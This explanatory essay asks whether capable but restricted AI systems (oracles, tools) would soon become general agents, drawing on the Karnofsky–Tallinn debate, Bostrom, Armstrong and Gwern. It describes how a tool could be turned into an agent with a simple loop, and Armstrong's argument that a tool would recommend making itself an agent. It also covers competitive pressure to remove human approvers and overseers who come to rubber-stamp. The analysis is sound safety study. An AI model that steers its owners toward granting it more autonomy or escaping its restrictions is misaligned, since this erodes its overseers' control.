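# Would a Capable but Restricted AI Soon Lead to Full General Intelligence?

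## What a restricted AI is, and what the argument claims

A restricted AI is a capable AI system that its makers deliberately limit. They may limit the subjects it covers, its power to act, who may use it, or its use in building better AI. For more than twenty years, people worried about very powerful AI have proposed such systems as a safer alternative to building a machine that can do nearly everything and releasing it without restrictions. Critics have argued for about as long that the restricted stage would be short, because whoever could build such a system could soon build an unrestricted one, and if the first builder held back, somebody else would go ahead.

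A route planner and a self-driving car illustrate the difference. Both find a route from one address to another. The planner shows it on a map, and a person decides whether to take it and does the driving, whereas the car follows the route itself. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) debated this example at length in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, pointed out that Google Maps does not drive anyone's car unless somebody connects it to the car, which he thought neither easy nor tempting. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who funded research on AI risk, thought that connecting a powerful enough planner would be close to trivial and the pressure to do it enormous.

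### Terms

Narrow AI performs well in one or a few fields, such as chess or predicting protein structures. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, including work that nobody built it for. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

Those words describe how much a system can do, while others describe how it uses that ability. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. A tool produces information or plans for people to use but does not carry out the plans itself. An agent chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal.

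Oracles and tools overlap, which has caused some trouble. Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, complained that the oracles he read about were really boxed agents, with aims of their own, that people hoped to control by force. A tool, on his account, has no aims. It scores the options and displays the scores. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later let the word "oracle" cover both designs. The choice of design matters a great deal for safety, but less for how long the system stays an oracle, since somebody could connect the answers of either kind to a machine that acts.

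### Four ways to restrict a system

A limit on breadth confines a system to its field. A program that predicts protein structures cannot plan a marketing campaign, whatever permissions it has. A limit on action can leave a system with knowledge it has no means to act on. For example, a general oracle might know exactly how to book a flight but have no connection to the airline.

Limits on access allow only a few people to use a system. Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, thought it obvious that the owners of a powerful oracle would have to ration the right to ask it questions, since a terrorist could ask how best to destroy the world. Finally, the makers can keep a system from doing AI research, including research on itself. Tallinn imagined mechanisms to limit an oracle's ability to examine its own workings. Karnofsky proposed a milder limit, in which a tool could help improve itself but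 the process would stop after a fixed number of rounds, so that the result would be another tool.

A designer can impose any of these restrictions without the others. The self-driving car acts, but only on roads. A general agent that one government keeps secret is restricted only in who can use it. *From Superintelligence*, a reader's notes on Bostrom's later book, lists finer gradations, including oracles that answer only in mathematics, oracles that give only probabilities or a yes or no, and systems that carry out commands in a single domain.

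Lifting a limit on breadth usually requires someone to invent or train something, whereas lifting a limit on action, access or research use only requires someone to change a decision. The exception is a general system that its makers have merely instructed to stick to one subject. Much of the disagreement about how long restrictions would last comes from people picturing different restrictions.

### How the question arose

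*Oracle AI*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, where much of this debate took place, credits Bostrom with the name. By December 2005 members of an AI mailing list were already arguing over how long an oracle would remain harmless. One of them, Michael Wilson, thought an oracle would be easier to build than the alternatives, but he called it hopelessly naive to make one generally available. He expected only a "short space of time" to pass before some fool asked it how to build a seed AI, a program designed to improve itself into something far more powerful.

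Bostrom did not dispute this in his reply, but asked what the same people would do without an oracle. A reckless owner who asked dangerous questions would presumably have built a dangerous machine directly, while a careful one could ask the oracle how to make the next steps safer. This point has held up well, and the restricted stage may be worth having even if it is short.

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) objected to the proposal on different grounds. He argued that a machine needs goals even to decide how to think, what to learn and which answer to pick, so a powerful oracle already contains the dangerous part. His claim that the restriction was never real is separate from the claim that a real restriction would soon end. One commenter on the essay came closer to the second claim. He wrote that an AI that only gives advice leaves slow humans in the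 loop, and that its owners would soon face an army of robots from somebody who had followed a different strategy. Another commenter objected that if researchers can cooperate on building friendly AI, they can also agree to build only oracles.

The exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn went further than either of these. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on the competitive pressure to let AI act, traces the idea of "tool AI" to this exchange. Karnofsky imagined an AGI that worked like Google Maps. It would predict the results of possible actions, pick the best one and report it. Tallinn's email to him of 25 May 2011 included what are now the three standard routes out of restriction.

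Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to add a main loop, a short program that repeatedly queries the predictor in pursuit of some goal. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." Tallinn also asked whether an obvious way to strengthen the system would be to have it improve its own code. Karnofsky said maybe, but human powers of prediction came from millions of years of trial and error in the real world, and even a much smarter machine might find no way to improve them without trials of its own. He added that an owner would want medicines or superweapons first. Finally, Tallinn argued that if several groups had such systems, each would feel pressure to make its own the strongest and to cut the time it spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed but thought this hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner would probably already have won.

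Tallinn and Karnofsky did not reach agreement. Tallinn saw a less than 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, that the first AGI would be a planner of this kind, have no harmful side effects, and never be used to create another class of AGI. Karnofsky thought this scenario was a slightly unfair summary of his position but close enough. He attributed their differences mostly to intuitions about how people would behave and to how one should handle uncertainty, rather than to computer science.

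Karnofsky made his case to a wider public in 2012, proposing that programmers separate choosing an action from executing it and leave out the execution. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) then gave the debate its standard vocabulary. In addition to oracles and tools, the book describes genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next, and sovereigns, which act on their own in pursuit of goals that may be long-range. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, noted that an AI doing an office job on its own would count as a sovereign, although the term suggests something grander.

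Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, also summed up this debate in one question: "How stable are the castes?" Bostrom had observed that the types can more or less emulate one another, so they do not differ in what they could ultimately do. Grace asked how likely they are to turn into one another, how likely an attempt to make one type is to produce another, and which would win out if all were available for similar work. She offered these questions as research projects and did not answer them.

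### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument for a short restricted stage has four premises.

1. Somebody builds a restricted AI of sufficient capability.
2. The know-how behind it covers most of what AGI requires.
3. Somebody, whether the builder or another party, has the motive and the means to supply the rest.
4. Supplying the rest takes little time.

Therefore AGI follows soon after the restricted AI.

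One commenter on Karnofsky's 2012 text made most of this argument in two sentences, arguing that when we have the technology for a tool AGI we will have the technology for an agent AGI, and that we will want agents no less than we do now. The commenter covers the know-how and the motive but omits how soon agent AGI would follow, as people usually do when they make the argument informally.

How much know-how carries over is a separate question from how long the remainder takes. The know-how premise failed for the route planner because planning a route turned out to be a small part of driving. A car also has to see the road and cope with pedestrians, and people used route planners every day for well over a decade before any company ran taxis without drivers. The time premise can fail even where the know-how premise holds, if the last missing piece can only come from slow experiment. Karnofsky's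 remark about evolution describes such a case.

The word "means" is a weak spot in the motive premise. Another commenter on Karnofsky's text compared agents to the atomic bomb, arguing that once people can conceive of such a thing, they will not rest until they have it. Someone replied that, so far as anyone knows, nobody has built a cobalt bomb, a design meant to spread lasting radioactive contamination. But he conceded that such weapons take massive infrastructure and political will, whereas an agent, once computers are fast enough, should take only the knowledge of how to make one. Whether that is true of AI on the present scale is an empirical question, and the commenters had little evidence about it in 2012.

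The three routes Tallinn raised support different parts of the argument. Conversion, which means changing or adding to a restricted system to make it unrestricted, supports the claim that most of the know-how already exists. If the addition is as small as a main loop, conversion also supports the claim that little time is needed. It gives no reason to think anyone will want to convert a system, but competition does. A cautious builder cannot control its rivals, and the delay it can count on is no longer than the follower lag, the time between one developer reaching a capability and others matching it. Competition is not evidence of how hard the missing work is, though.

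Research feedback is the loop in which AI speeds up AI research and that research produces better AI. It mainly affects how soon full general intelligence would follow. It can also make up for a weak know-how premise, because machines may do even a large amount of missing work quickly.

The argument is therefore much stronger against some restrictions than others. If a general system lacks only permission to act, conversion makes the remaining work look small and competition provides people who want it done, so only law, agreement or restraint could keep the restriction in place. For a narrow system, conversion adds very little to the argument, which then depends almost entirely on research feedback. That feedback works only if the system's field is AI research or something close to it, such as programming. A system that predicts protein structures at a superhuman level could remain narrow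 indefinitely.

The motive premise could also fail for a reason unrelated to restraint, since the first owner of a strong restricted system might use it to stop everyone else from building AGI. Tallinn considered whether people equipped with narrow AI could delay or block AGI, for instance through a world government, and put the probability at "nontrivial but significantly below 50%".

### How capable, how soon, and capable of what

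A pocket calculator is a superhuman oracle. It answers arithmetic questions faster and more reliably than any person and does nothing else, and Grace lists it among Bostrom's examples of oracles. Nobody expects it to lead to AGI, because the know-how behind arithmetic covers almost none of what AGI requires. A sudden jump to superhuman skill doesn't change this. Karnofsky observed that once people worked out how to make computers do arithmetic, computers surpassed humans at it almost immediately, without rewriting their own code.

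The other extreme is an oracle that can answer any question in ordinary language. Bostrom calls building one an AI-complete problem, meaning it is as hard as building general intelligence. If "sufficiently capable" means capable in that way, the know-how premise is true almost by definition, and the argument establishes little beyond what it assumes. Tallinn put the same dilemma to Karnofsky. He argued that either the imagined planner fell well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people, and was safe only for that reason, or it was a full oracle that looked safe because they were considering only narrow uses of it. The cases worth arguing about are systems between the calculator and the general oracle, which do some important kinds of work very well and others badly.

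What counts as "soon" depends on what someone hopes to do in the meantime. Karnofsky thought a head start of at least a week would be plenty for an owner who wanted to seize control. For a government that needs to write and pass a law, two years is short. A forecast that AGI will follow "soon" is therefore hard to assess unless the forecaster gives a number and says what the interval is for.

The endpoint also depends on what "full capability" means. If it means being able to do most intellectual work, a general oracle already has it, so there is no interval. If it means an agent doing that work in the world, the interval is the time people take to connect the system and trust it. If it means superintelligence, a great deal of research may remain, and the argument depends mostly on the feedback route. The 2011 exchange shifted between these meanings. By late June Tallinn was assuming a machine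 better than the best human teams at every intellectual task, which this report calls superintelligence, but both men kept calling it AGI.

Today's leading general-purpose models are far less restricted than a calculator. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, calls their coverage of different tasks triumphant but still classes them as "broader narrow intelligence", because people must prompt and tune them for new tasks and because a model cannot change its own structure to suit the problem. The point about prompting and tuning has some force, since a system that needs an expert to set up each new job is less general than it looks. I doubt that the point about structure has any force.

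People do not restructure their brains to suit a problem either, and a model that can write and run a different kind of program has most of the benefits of restructuring itself.

These models also act, because developers connect them to a scaffold, ordinary software that feeds a model results, stores its notes and executes its outputs. With a scaffold, a model can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again for hours. On the scale from calculator to general agent, these models are near the general end in breadth. The remaining restrictions on them mostly concern who may use them and for what.

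## The view that a good question-answering system is almost a general agent

Suppose a company owns an oracle that answers any question in ordinary language as well as an expert would. According to the conversion argument, the company has already done nearly all the work of building a general agent, and a competent programmer could do the rest in a few days. This is true only if the oracle contains most of what an agent needs and the rest is easy to add.

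### What a general oracle already contains

Ordinary questions can be about anything. Someone who asks why the bridge in her town is closed needs an answer that draws on engineering, local politics and a guess at what she already knows. Bostrom thought an oracle, a system that could answer such questions, would be as hard to build as general intelligence itself. He also thought its builder could probably make a system with a decent grasp of what people intend, not just what they say. An agent needs that grasp because people rarely spell out everything they want done.

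Bostrom observed that the types of system can emulate one another, a point Grace took up in *Superintelligence 15*. A genie becomes an oracle if its owner only ever commands it to answer questions. An oracle's owner can use it as a genie by asking how to get something done and following the instructions, or by asking for a genie's source code and running it. Asking for source code is close to the request for a seed AI that worried Michael Wilson in his exchange with Bostrom. Bostrom therefore sees the real difference between the types as which safety precautions work on them.

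Some of these substitutions require a much more capable oracle than others. An oracle would have to be about as good at AI engineering as its builders to design a new genie from scratch. But it would only have to be a fair programmer to write a short program that connects its answers to a machine, and its owner could write that program without its help.

### From an answer to an action

Karnofsky meant his definition of a tool to show how safe such a system could be, but it also shows how little separates a tool from an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* describes a tool that calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed body of data. The tool then presents the result to a person, along with the action's likely effects and the other options that scored well. An agent does the same calculation and then executes the action.

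In 2011 Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed a sketch of the tool as a short program whose last line reports the best action it has found. Karnofsky noted that only one step, predicting the outcome of each action, required abilities beyond those of existing people and computers. A programmer could turn the sketch into an agent by replacing "report" with "execute" in the last line.

A single executed action is not enough, though. An agent acts over many steps and has to respond to what happens, while Karnofsky's tool treats its data as fixed. The programmer therefore also needs a loop. Imagine a shop whose website has stopped accepting payments, and an oracle that knows a lot about computers. The shop's owner could write a program that does the following:

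1. Send the oracle the goal, a list of available commands and a record of everything done so far, and ask which command should come next.
2. Run the command in the oracle's answer.
3. Add the command and its result to the record.
4. Return to step 1, unless the oracle answers that the job is finished.

The oracle might ask for the error log, see that a security certificate has expired, and give the commands to order a new certificate, install it and make a test purchase. The oracle only answers questions, and the goal is in the program around it. Karnofsky may well be right that a tool has no wants, but the oracle doesn't need any to do this job for the shop's owner.

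This is the main loop that Tallinn asked about, which he also called a "master" program. In his example, it repeatedly queries an oracle for the packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky thought that a program limited to sending data might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied person could. A loop can do only what its commands allow, but sending data is enough to place orders and hire people.

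A person could also carry out step 2 by hand, reading each answer and doing what it recommends. The loop would be slower but otherwise work the same way. In the comments on *Superintelligence 16*, a 2014 discussion of Bostrom's pages on tools, one defender of the idea defined a tool as something that always waits and does nothing by default. By that definition, the shop's oracle remains a tool, but the oracle and the loop together make an agent. Another commenter thought the distinction between tool and agent mostly vanishes once somebody presses the start button.

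Attaching a loop requires no AI expertise or access to the oracle's inner workings. Anyone who can send the oracle questions automatically can do it, and developers have since turned chat models into agents in much this way. An owner who wants to prevent this therefore has to control who can ask questions, and how, as well as leaving out the execution step.

### Questions that nobody can answer yet

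The shop's oracle only had to know things that some people already know. Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky dealt with harder questions. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (Ben West, 2023) summarizes part of that reply as claiming that tool AI is nontrivial and not obviously how AGI should or will be developed. The part most relevant to conversion is an example about Rubik's Cube.

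Karnofsky had imagined that researchers would work out how the human brain makes predictions and run the same method on better hardware. Yudkowsky replied that the brain's method cannot find a solution of at most 20 moves for any given position of a Rubik's Cube. Computer scientists took about 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and about 15 more to write a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. They succeeded by studying the structure of the puzzle and inventing a procedure that works quite differently from human intuition. To beat humanity's best answers to questions like this, an oracle must therefore be able to do original research in computer science and write its own programs, even if it never changes its own code.

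An oracle with those abilities already has some of the hardest skills anyone would want in an agent, and adding a loop would be easy by comparison. The example is much less relevant to an oracle that only draws on existing knowledge, which could answer the cube question by finding the published program. The first commercially useful oracles might be of this kind, so the argument might not fully apply until people expect answers that no human has.

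Yudkowsky mainly argued that a tool needs the same safety specialists as an agent, since the two would be much alike inside. He listed four parts of Karnofsky's program that nobody had explained how to build: an understanding of what the user wants, a model of the world, a planner that finds good plans without trying every possibility, and a way to explain the chosen plan to the user. An agent needs only the first three, so a tool may be harder to build.

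Explaining answers is a large part of a question-answering system's work. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but it based the recommendation on a search through a tree of possible continuations too large for any person to read. Armstrong (2012) even wrote in *Tools versus agents* that the ability to summarize a plan honestly and readably seemed to be nearly the whole problem.

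Karnofsky later moved in this direction. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he said that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He still thought tools had potential, but saw a greater risk than before that the approach would prove infeasible. If agents are easier to build, some developers may skip the oracle stage.

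### Plans that use the planner

Armstrong (2014) argues in *Tools want to become agents* that if a highly capable tool were asked for the best plan to achieve almost any goal, it would recommend turning itself into an agent with that goal. The plan must be within the means of the person in charge, such as money, energy and social influence. Those means include the tool itself, which may be the most valuable of them if it is highly capable. The smarter the tool is, the better the plan of turning it into an agent becomes.

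This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might involve copying the tool's software into an agent, or ensuring that people keep coming back for advice and following it, which Armstrong regards as an indirect way of making the tool an agent. Although the title refers to wanting, the core of the argument works for a tool with no wants, because the tool only has to rank plans and include itself among the resources. Similarly, a management consultant can honestly recommend that a client hire her to carry out her own plan.

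Such a plan may well be the best one. Armstrong had noted in *Tools versus agents* that agents are much more useful when a plan involves research and experiments. A plan written in advance has to specify what to do after every possible result. If a project involves 30 experiments, each with two possible outcomes, a complete plan has to cover more than a billion sequences of results. A system that sees each result as it arrives only has to deal with the sequence that occurs.

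One commenter on the 2014 post objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would not create an agent with an endless goal, just as Google Maps, asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, does not give the route to Timbuktu. Armstrong answered that even if a tool is told to suggest a plan and stop, the plan itself could turn the tool into an agent. He is right, but only if the plans the tool considers include ones that use the tool itself. The plans Google Maps considers do not, so it would never recommend that somebody connect it to the steering wheel.

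Armstrong did not claim to know how often the condition would hold. He said he could construct a toy case in which a tool's top plan is to become an agent, and that the real question was how far such a case applies to the world. The argument gives good reason to expect that the owner of a strong tool would receive instructions for converting it into an agent, with an estimate of the benefits. Even where the case does apply, the owner would have to read the plan and could reject it.

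### How reliable each step has to be

A loop queries the oracle many times in a row, so small error rates compound. If a job takes *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is *pⁿ*. For a job of 100 steps, that chance is about 37% if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and about 90% if each succeeds 99.9% of the time.

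| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that gets 99% of questions right would do superbly in almost any examination, yet it would fail most 100-step jobs if run in a loop as an agent. Improving it to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point to its examination score, but it would go from finishing about one job in three to finishing nine in ten. When errors become ten times rarer, an agent can take on jobs about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

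The conversion argument tends to leave out the oracle's error rate. The loop might take a day to write, but the resulting agent is of little use for long jobs until the oracle makes few enough mistakes, which could take years. If error rates halved every year, for example, the fall from 1% to 0.1% would take a little over three years. People who watched only the examination scores during that time would see little improvement, and might be surprised when the system suddenly became a useful agent.

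This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because one failure need not ruin a job. People make mistakes all the time on long jobs and usually notice them. Suppose a check after each step catches nine failures out of ten, and the agent can then retry the step. With 99% success per attempt, only about one step in a thousand then ends in an uncaught failure. The chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%, although the oracle has not improved. The test purchase on the shop's website is one such check.

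Some failures, such as a payment to the wrong account, are beyond repair by the time a check finds them. If a fifth of all failures are like that and the check catches nine-tenths of the others, the chance of finishing the same job is only about 75%. Checks also work badly when the cause of the error affects them too. An oracle that has misunderstood the job may misunderstand it again when the loop uses it to review its own work.

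The calculation is also too pessimistic because it assumes that steps fail independently. Suppose half of all jobs are easy enough for every step to succeed, while in the other half each step succeeds 98% of the time. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time, but the agent finishes 57% of its 100-step jobs instead of 37%. An owner who could tell the two kinds of job apart would give the agent only the easy ones and could start using it much earlier.

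So how soon an answerer becomes a good agent depends partly on how well it can notice its own mistakes, undo them and recognize jobs it cannot do. Ordinary question-answering tests are not direct measures of these abilities. The calculation also suggests why tools may be common for a while even without restrictions. When an oracle is wrong one time in a hundred, it is well worth having a person read every answer before acting on it. As errors become rarer, that person catches fewer of them for the same effort.

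### What the loop may not supply

An oracle may also lack something that repeated questions can't provide. Memory is the easiest gap to fill. Bostrom suggested resetting an oracle after each question, which would leave it with no memory of earlier questions. The record in the shop owner's program makes up for this, much as written notes help a person with amnesia. But if each step adds 500 words to the record, a job of 1,000 steps produces half a million. At some point the program has to decide what to leave out, and a step can also fail because the program left out something it needed.

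Learning on the job is more difficult. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* points out that deep learning systems normally have a training phase and then permanently stop learning once released, whereas people keep learning. Notes help here too, since an agent can write down that a certain supplier never replies on Fridays, but they are a poor substitute for practice. A system that handles its thousandth customer complaint no better than its first is at a disadvantage against a person who has spent months improving. Developers can train a new version on records of the old version's work, but this doesn't help a version learn while it is in use.

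Long-term planning poses a similar problem. An oracle that could answer every question well would, by definition, give good answers about what to do over the next year. But a real system might do very well on questions with short answers and still plan badly, so that every command looks sensible but the job never gets finished. The shop's program could ask for an overall plan at the start and a review of it every 50 steps, but this would help only if the oracle can tell a good plan from a bad one.

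All of these gaps are in the oracle, and they weaken the premise that its builders already have most of the know-how for AGI. If learning from experience needed a new discovery, a general agent would have to wait for that discovery, however easy the loop was to write. None of the gaps matters much for hour-long jobs with good written instructions.

A loop cannot add breadth either. One commenter on *Tools versus agents* proposed an oracle that is given only a set of axioms, a statement to prove or disprove, and a description of the idealized computer it runs on, and that returns to its original state after each problem. Run in a loop, this oracle could work on mathematics indefinitely but would still have no information about everyday things such as shops. Another commenter replied that such a system would be tremendously useful for engineering if it also had information about real physics,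 and potentially very dangerous if it had enough information about the Earth and people.

### Easy to convert and likely to be converted

Karnofsky's main objection is that programmers can leave out the execution step. This does not assume that the system lacks any ability. His example was Watson, the IBM computer that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which could speak its best answer or display its top candidates with a score for each. He believed that nearly all modern software could work this way, and that intelligence itself probably involved weighing options before acting on any of them.

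But if a builder can leave out the step that carries out an action, someone else can add it, so the separation that makes Karnofsky's tool possible also makes it easy to convert into an agent. Reinforcement learning makes the separation less clear, since a system that learned by acting may have no readable list of options inside it. A builder can still intercept the action the system chooses and show it to a person before anything happens. That person then has to approve or reject it without seeing the alternatives or the reasons, which makes the approval less useful.

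Even if a system is easy to convert into an agent, people may choose not to convert it, just as nearly every landlord could enter a tenant's flat tonight but very few will. Armstrong's and Yudkowsky's arguments barely address whether anyone will do the conversion. Designs meant to stay passive, such as Scientist AI, depend on this restraint as well as on engineering.

Karnofsky expected people to connect software to machinery that acts only once they were very confident it was safe. This implies that tools would become agents late, but not how late. He also described how the change might happen in one area, data collection. A tool that needed more data would at first propose how to collect it, and people would review each proposal. Once they had seen certain steps work as intended, they would let the tool take those steps without review. If people did the same with purchases, repairs and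 correspondence, they would turn the tool into an agent one permission at a time, without making any single decision that looked reckless.

Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky had misjudged how software normally works. A computer reallocates memory and a car changes its fuel mix without asking the user, and factory robots and high-frequency trading programs also act without approval. People notice the programs that give advice because those are the ones they interact with. Designers removed humans from the other programs' decisions because human advice cost too much or added too little. These examples refute the idea that software is naturally advisory, but they are weaker evidence about a general oracle, since a bad fuel mix does limited damage and engineers can test for it thoroughly.

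Some writers doubted that removing the human would gain much. Bostrom compared an oracle that writes a blueprint for people to inspect with a genie that builds the thing itself. He thought the genie's extra speed and convenience hardly justified giving up the stronger methods available for containing an oracle. In the comments on *Superintelligence 16*, one supporter of tools argued that early human-level systems would need vast supercomputers and would not be cheap or plentiful, so humans would not necessarily be the scarce part of a team of people and AI. But the same commenter guessed that people might use tool AI for only about ten years, and so saw no danger of long-term instability.

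How long the restriction lasts also depends on how many people could end it. Suppose 100 people each control a capable oracle, and each independently has a 99% chance of leaving it unconverted for a year. The chance that all of them do so is only 37%, for the same reason that a 100-step job usually fails even when each step has a 99% chance of success. A law binding all the owners could improve those odds a great deal. Without one, it is not enough for owners to be very restrained on average. Tallinn called the arrangement inherently unstable because a single person, or even a bug, could connect the master program.

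## The view that competition would remove the restriction

The calculation for 100 oracle owners assumed that each decides independently, but competitors rarely do. Once one owner lets its system act, the others may lose customers or a war if they hold back, so the first conversion makes the next more likely.

Suppose two trading firms each employ someone to approve every order their software recommends, and each earns $10 million a year. If only one firm drops the approval step, it trades faster and earns $15 million, while the other's profit falls to $4 million. If both drop it, neither is faster than the other, both have more accidents, and each earns $8 million. A firm earns more without the step whatever its rival does, so both drop it and end up poorer, even though neither owner is reckless or wrong about the risks. A rule requiring both firms to keep the step would leave each $2 million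 better off, but a firm that kept it alone would earn $4 million less than if it had dropped it too.

### Fields where waiting for a person is costly

In their survey of safety proposals, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) concluded that oracles are unlikely to remain pure oracles for long. One of their examples is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to take part. Longer-term investors also gain from being faster than their competitors. Because a trading program improves with broader knowledge as well as speed, Sotala and Yampolskiy expected traders to adopt most advances toward general AI quickly, with little opportunity for anyone to vet the decisions.

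Their other main example is weapons. A person is "in the loop" if a robot may fire only on that person's order, and "on the loop" if the robot may fire by itself while the person watches and can intervene. The US military was trying to move from the first arrangement to the second. Crews of some missile defense systems already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

Sotala and Yampolskiy generalized from these examples to any broad field with high stakes, opponents and a need to act fast. They named corporate management, fraud detection and warfare as fields that would benefit from as much intelligence as possible. Management fits the description poorly, since a company can usually take a week over an important decision. Trading programs and missile interceptors are narrow AI, and where microseconds count, a small specialized program beats a large general one that takes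 seconds to answer. People in the fastest fields therefore have a reason to let narrow systems act, but not much reason to build general ones.

The survey also argues that companies have a reason to want broader systems, because engineers often have to redesign a narrow system for each new task. As companies automate routine work, the remaining work requires adaptability, so a system that can learn new jobs without redesign becomes more valuable. This pressure builds more slowly than an arms race, but it applies to nearly every industry.

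Some owners would remove the restriction even without a competitor. The survey cites the writer James Miller's point that someone close to death, or on the losing side of a war, might rationally free a dangerous system for a small chance of rescue. A few designers might free one because they think an advanced mind deserves freedom. A law that makes conversion unprofitable would do little to deter either group.

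A strong motive does not guarantee quick results, though. In 2000 the US Congress instructed the armed forces to make a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. In 2015 people were still driving practically all of them, because nobody had built a machine that could do the job.

### The cost of a human step

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* claims that agents are worth more than tools because they replace the human step. It also makes a separate claim, easily confused with the first, that agents become more intelligent than tools.

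The first claim rests on Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. Suppose people take a share *h* of the time that a job originally took, and machines now do the rest *s* times faster than before. The whole job then speeds up by this factor:

speedup = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

The speedup cannot exceed 1/*h*, however large *s* becomes. If human work takes up half of the job's original time, the job can go at most twice as fast, and if it takes up a tenth, at most ten times as fast.

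| Share of the original time that people take | Speedup with machines 10 times faster | Speedup with machines 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The formula also shows how much faster the job becomes without the person. The job takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s* of its original time with the person and (1 − *h*)/*s* without. If people take a tenth of the time at the start, removing them makes the job only 11% faster. It makes the job about twice as fast once the machines are ten times faster, and about twelve times as fast once they are 100 times faster. An owner who sensibly keeps the approval step today may therefore be much more tempted to remove it in a few years, even if the step itself has not changed.

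Speed matters in this way only when each decision is urgent. If loan officers are the slow step at a bank, it can hire ten times as many and handle ten times the applications. Each customer waits as long as before, and the bank pays more in wages, but it does not have to let a machine approve loans. A high-frequency trader can't solve the problem by hiring. Owners can also have people check only some of the actions. If human checks took a tenth of the original time, checking one action in ten raises the maximum speedup from ten times to 100 times. Most companies would probably try this before removing the approvers, so a restriction may weaken for years before anyone formally ends it.

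Google DeepMind researchers expect the same pressure in AI development. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that human feedback is slow and expensive, both in training and in overseeing systems in use, which creates pressure to make systems more autonomous. If AI takes over much of the world's intellectual work, they expect the tasks that still need people to become bottlenecks, adding to the pressure to automate them. They accept that a superhuman system could be an oracle, but they think the systems with the most impact will probably be fully autonomous agents. They don't estimate how strong the pressure is or how fast it works.

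Developers have responded to demand for agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to a 2025 book on AI risk, lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that promoted agents that year, and attributes this to demand from users and investors.

### When the person makes things worse

A person in the loop may also cause mistakes. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with computer help. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players let several programs suggest moves and picked among them. By about 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games.

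A useful reviewer can become harmful as the system it reviews improves, even if the reviewer gets no worse. Suppose a reviewer catches half of a system's errors but also spoils 1% of its correct answers. If the system gets 50 answers in 1,000 wrong, the reviewer prevents 25 errors and adds about ten. If the system improves until it gets only ten wrong, the reviewer prevents five and still adds about ten, so the owner could improve the results by removing the reviewer.

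Chess is an unusually simple case, because the result shows who was right and losing a game harms nobody. In medicine or war, a human reviewer may know something about the patient or the area that the system does not, and a court may want to hold a person responsible for the decision.

People who are supposed to review an AI's recommendations can also start approving them without checking. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss APACHE, an expert system that advised doctors, and a worry that as the profession came to trust it, doctors would follow its recommendations automatically and find them hard to challenge. Officials have a further reason to defer, since following the recommended procedure protects them from blame. Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe robots that point out snipers to soldiers. If the soldiers always shoot where the robot points, arming the robot only removes a formality. In each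 of these cases a person would still be in the loop, but the restriction would no longer do what its designers intended.

### Whether agents learn more than tools

Gwern's second claim is that a system learns better if it can choose its own data, computation and experiments. Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. If she plans all her tests in advance, she needs about 1,000 to find it to within one degree. If she instead runs each test halfway between the highest temperature the material has survived and the lowest at which it has failed, she needs only ten. In general, when the allowed error is a fraction *ε* of the range, the number of tests is proportional to 1/*ε* for the fixed plan and to log(1/*ε*) for the adaptive one.

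A tool can get this benefit too, if it proposes each test and a person carries it out. Approving ten tests is little work. The restriction becomes a burden when the system needs millions of trials, as when a robot arm learns to grip by trial and error. Random movements almost never produce a successful grip, so the system has to use what it learns from each attempt to improve the next. At that scale, the objection is again that people are slow.

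Most of the choices Gwern lists involve no action in the outside world. A system may choose which part of a picture to study closely, how long to work on a hard question, or which examples to train on next. An oracle can do all of this and still only answer questions. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself, which is in a clear sense learning by action. But in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, it showed its moves on a screen and a team member placed the stones.

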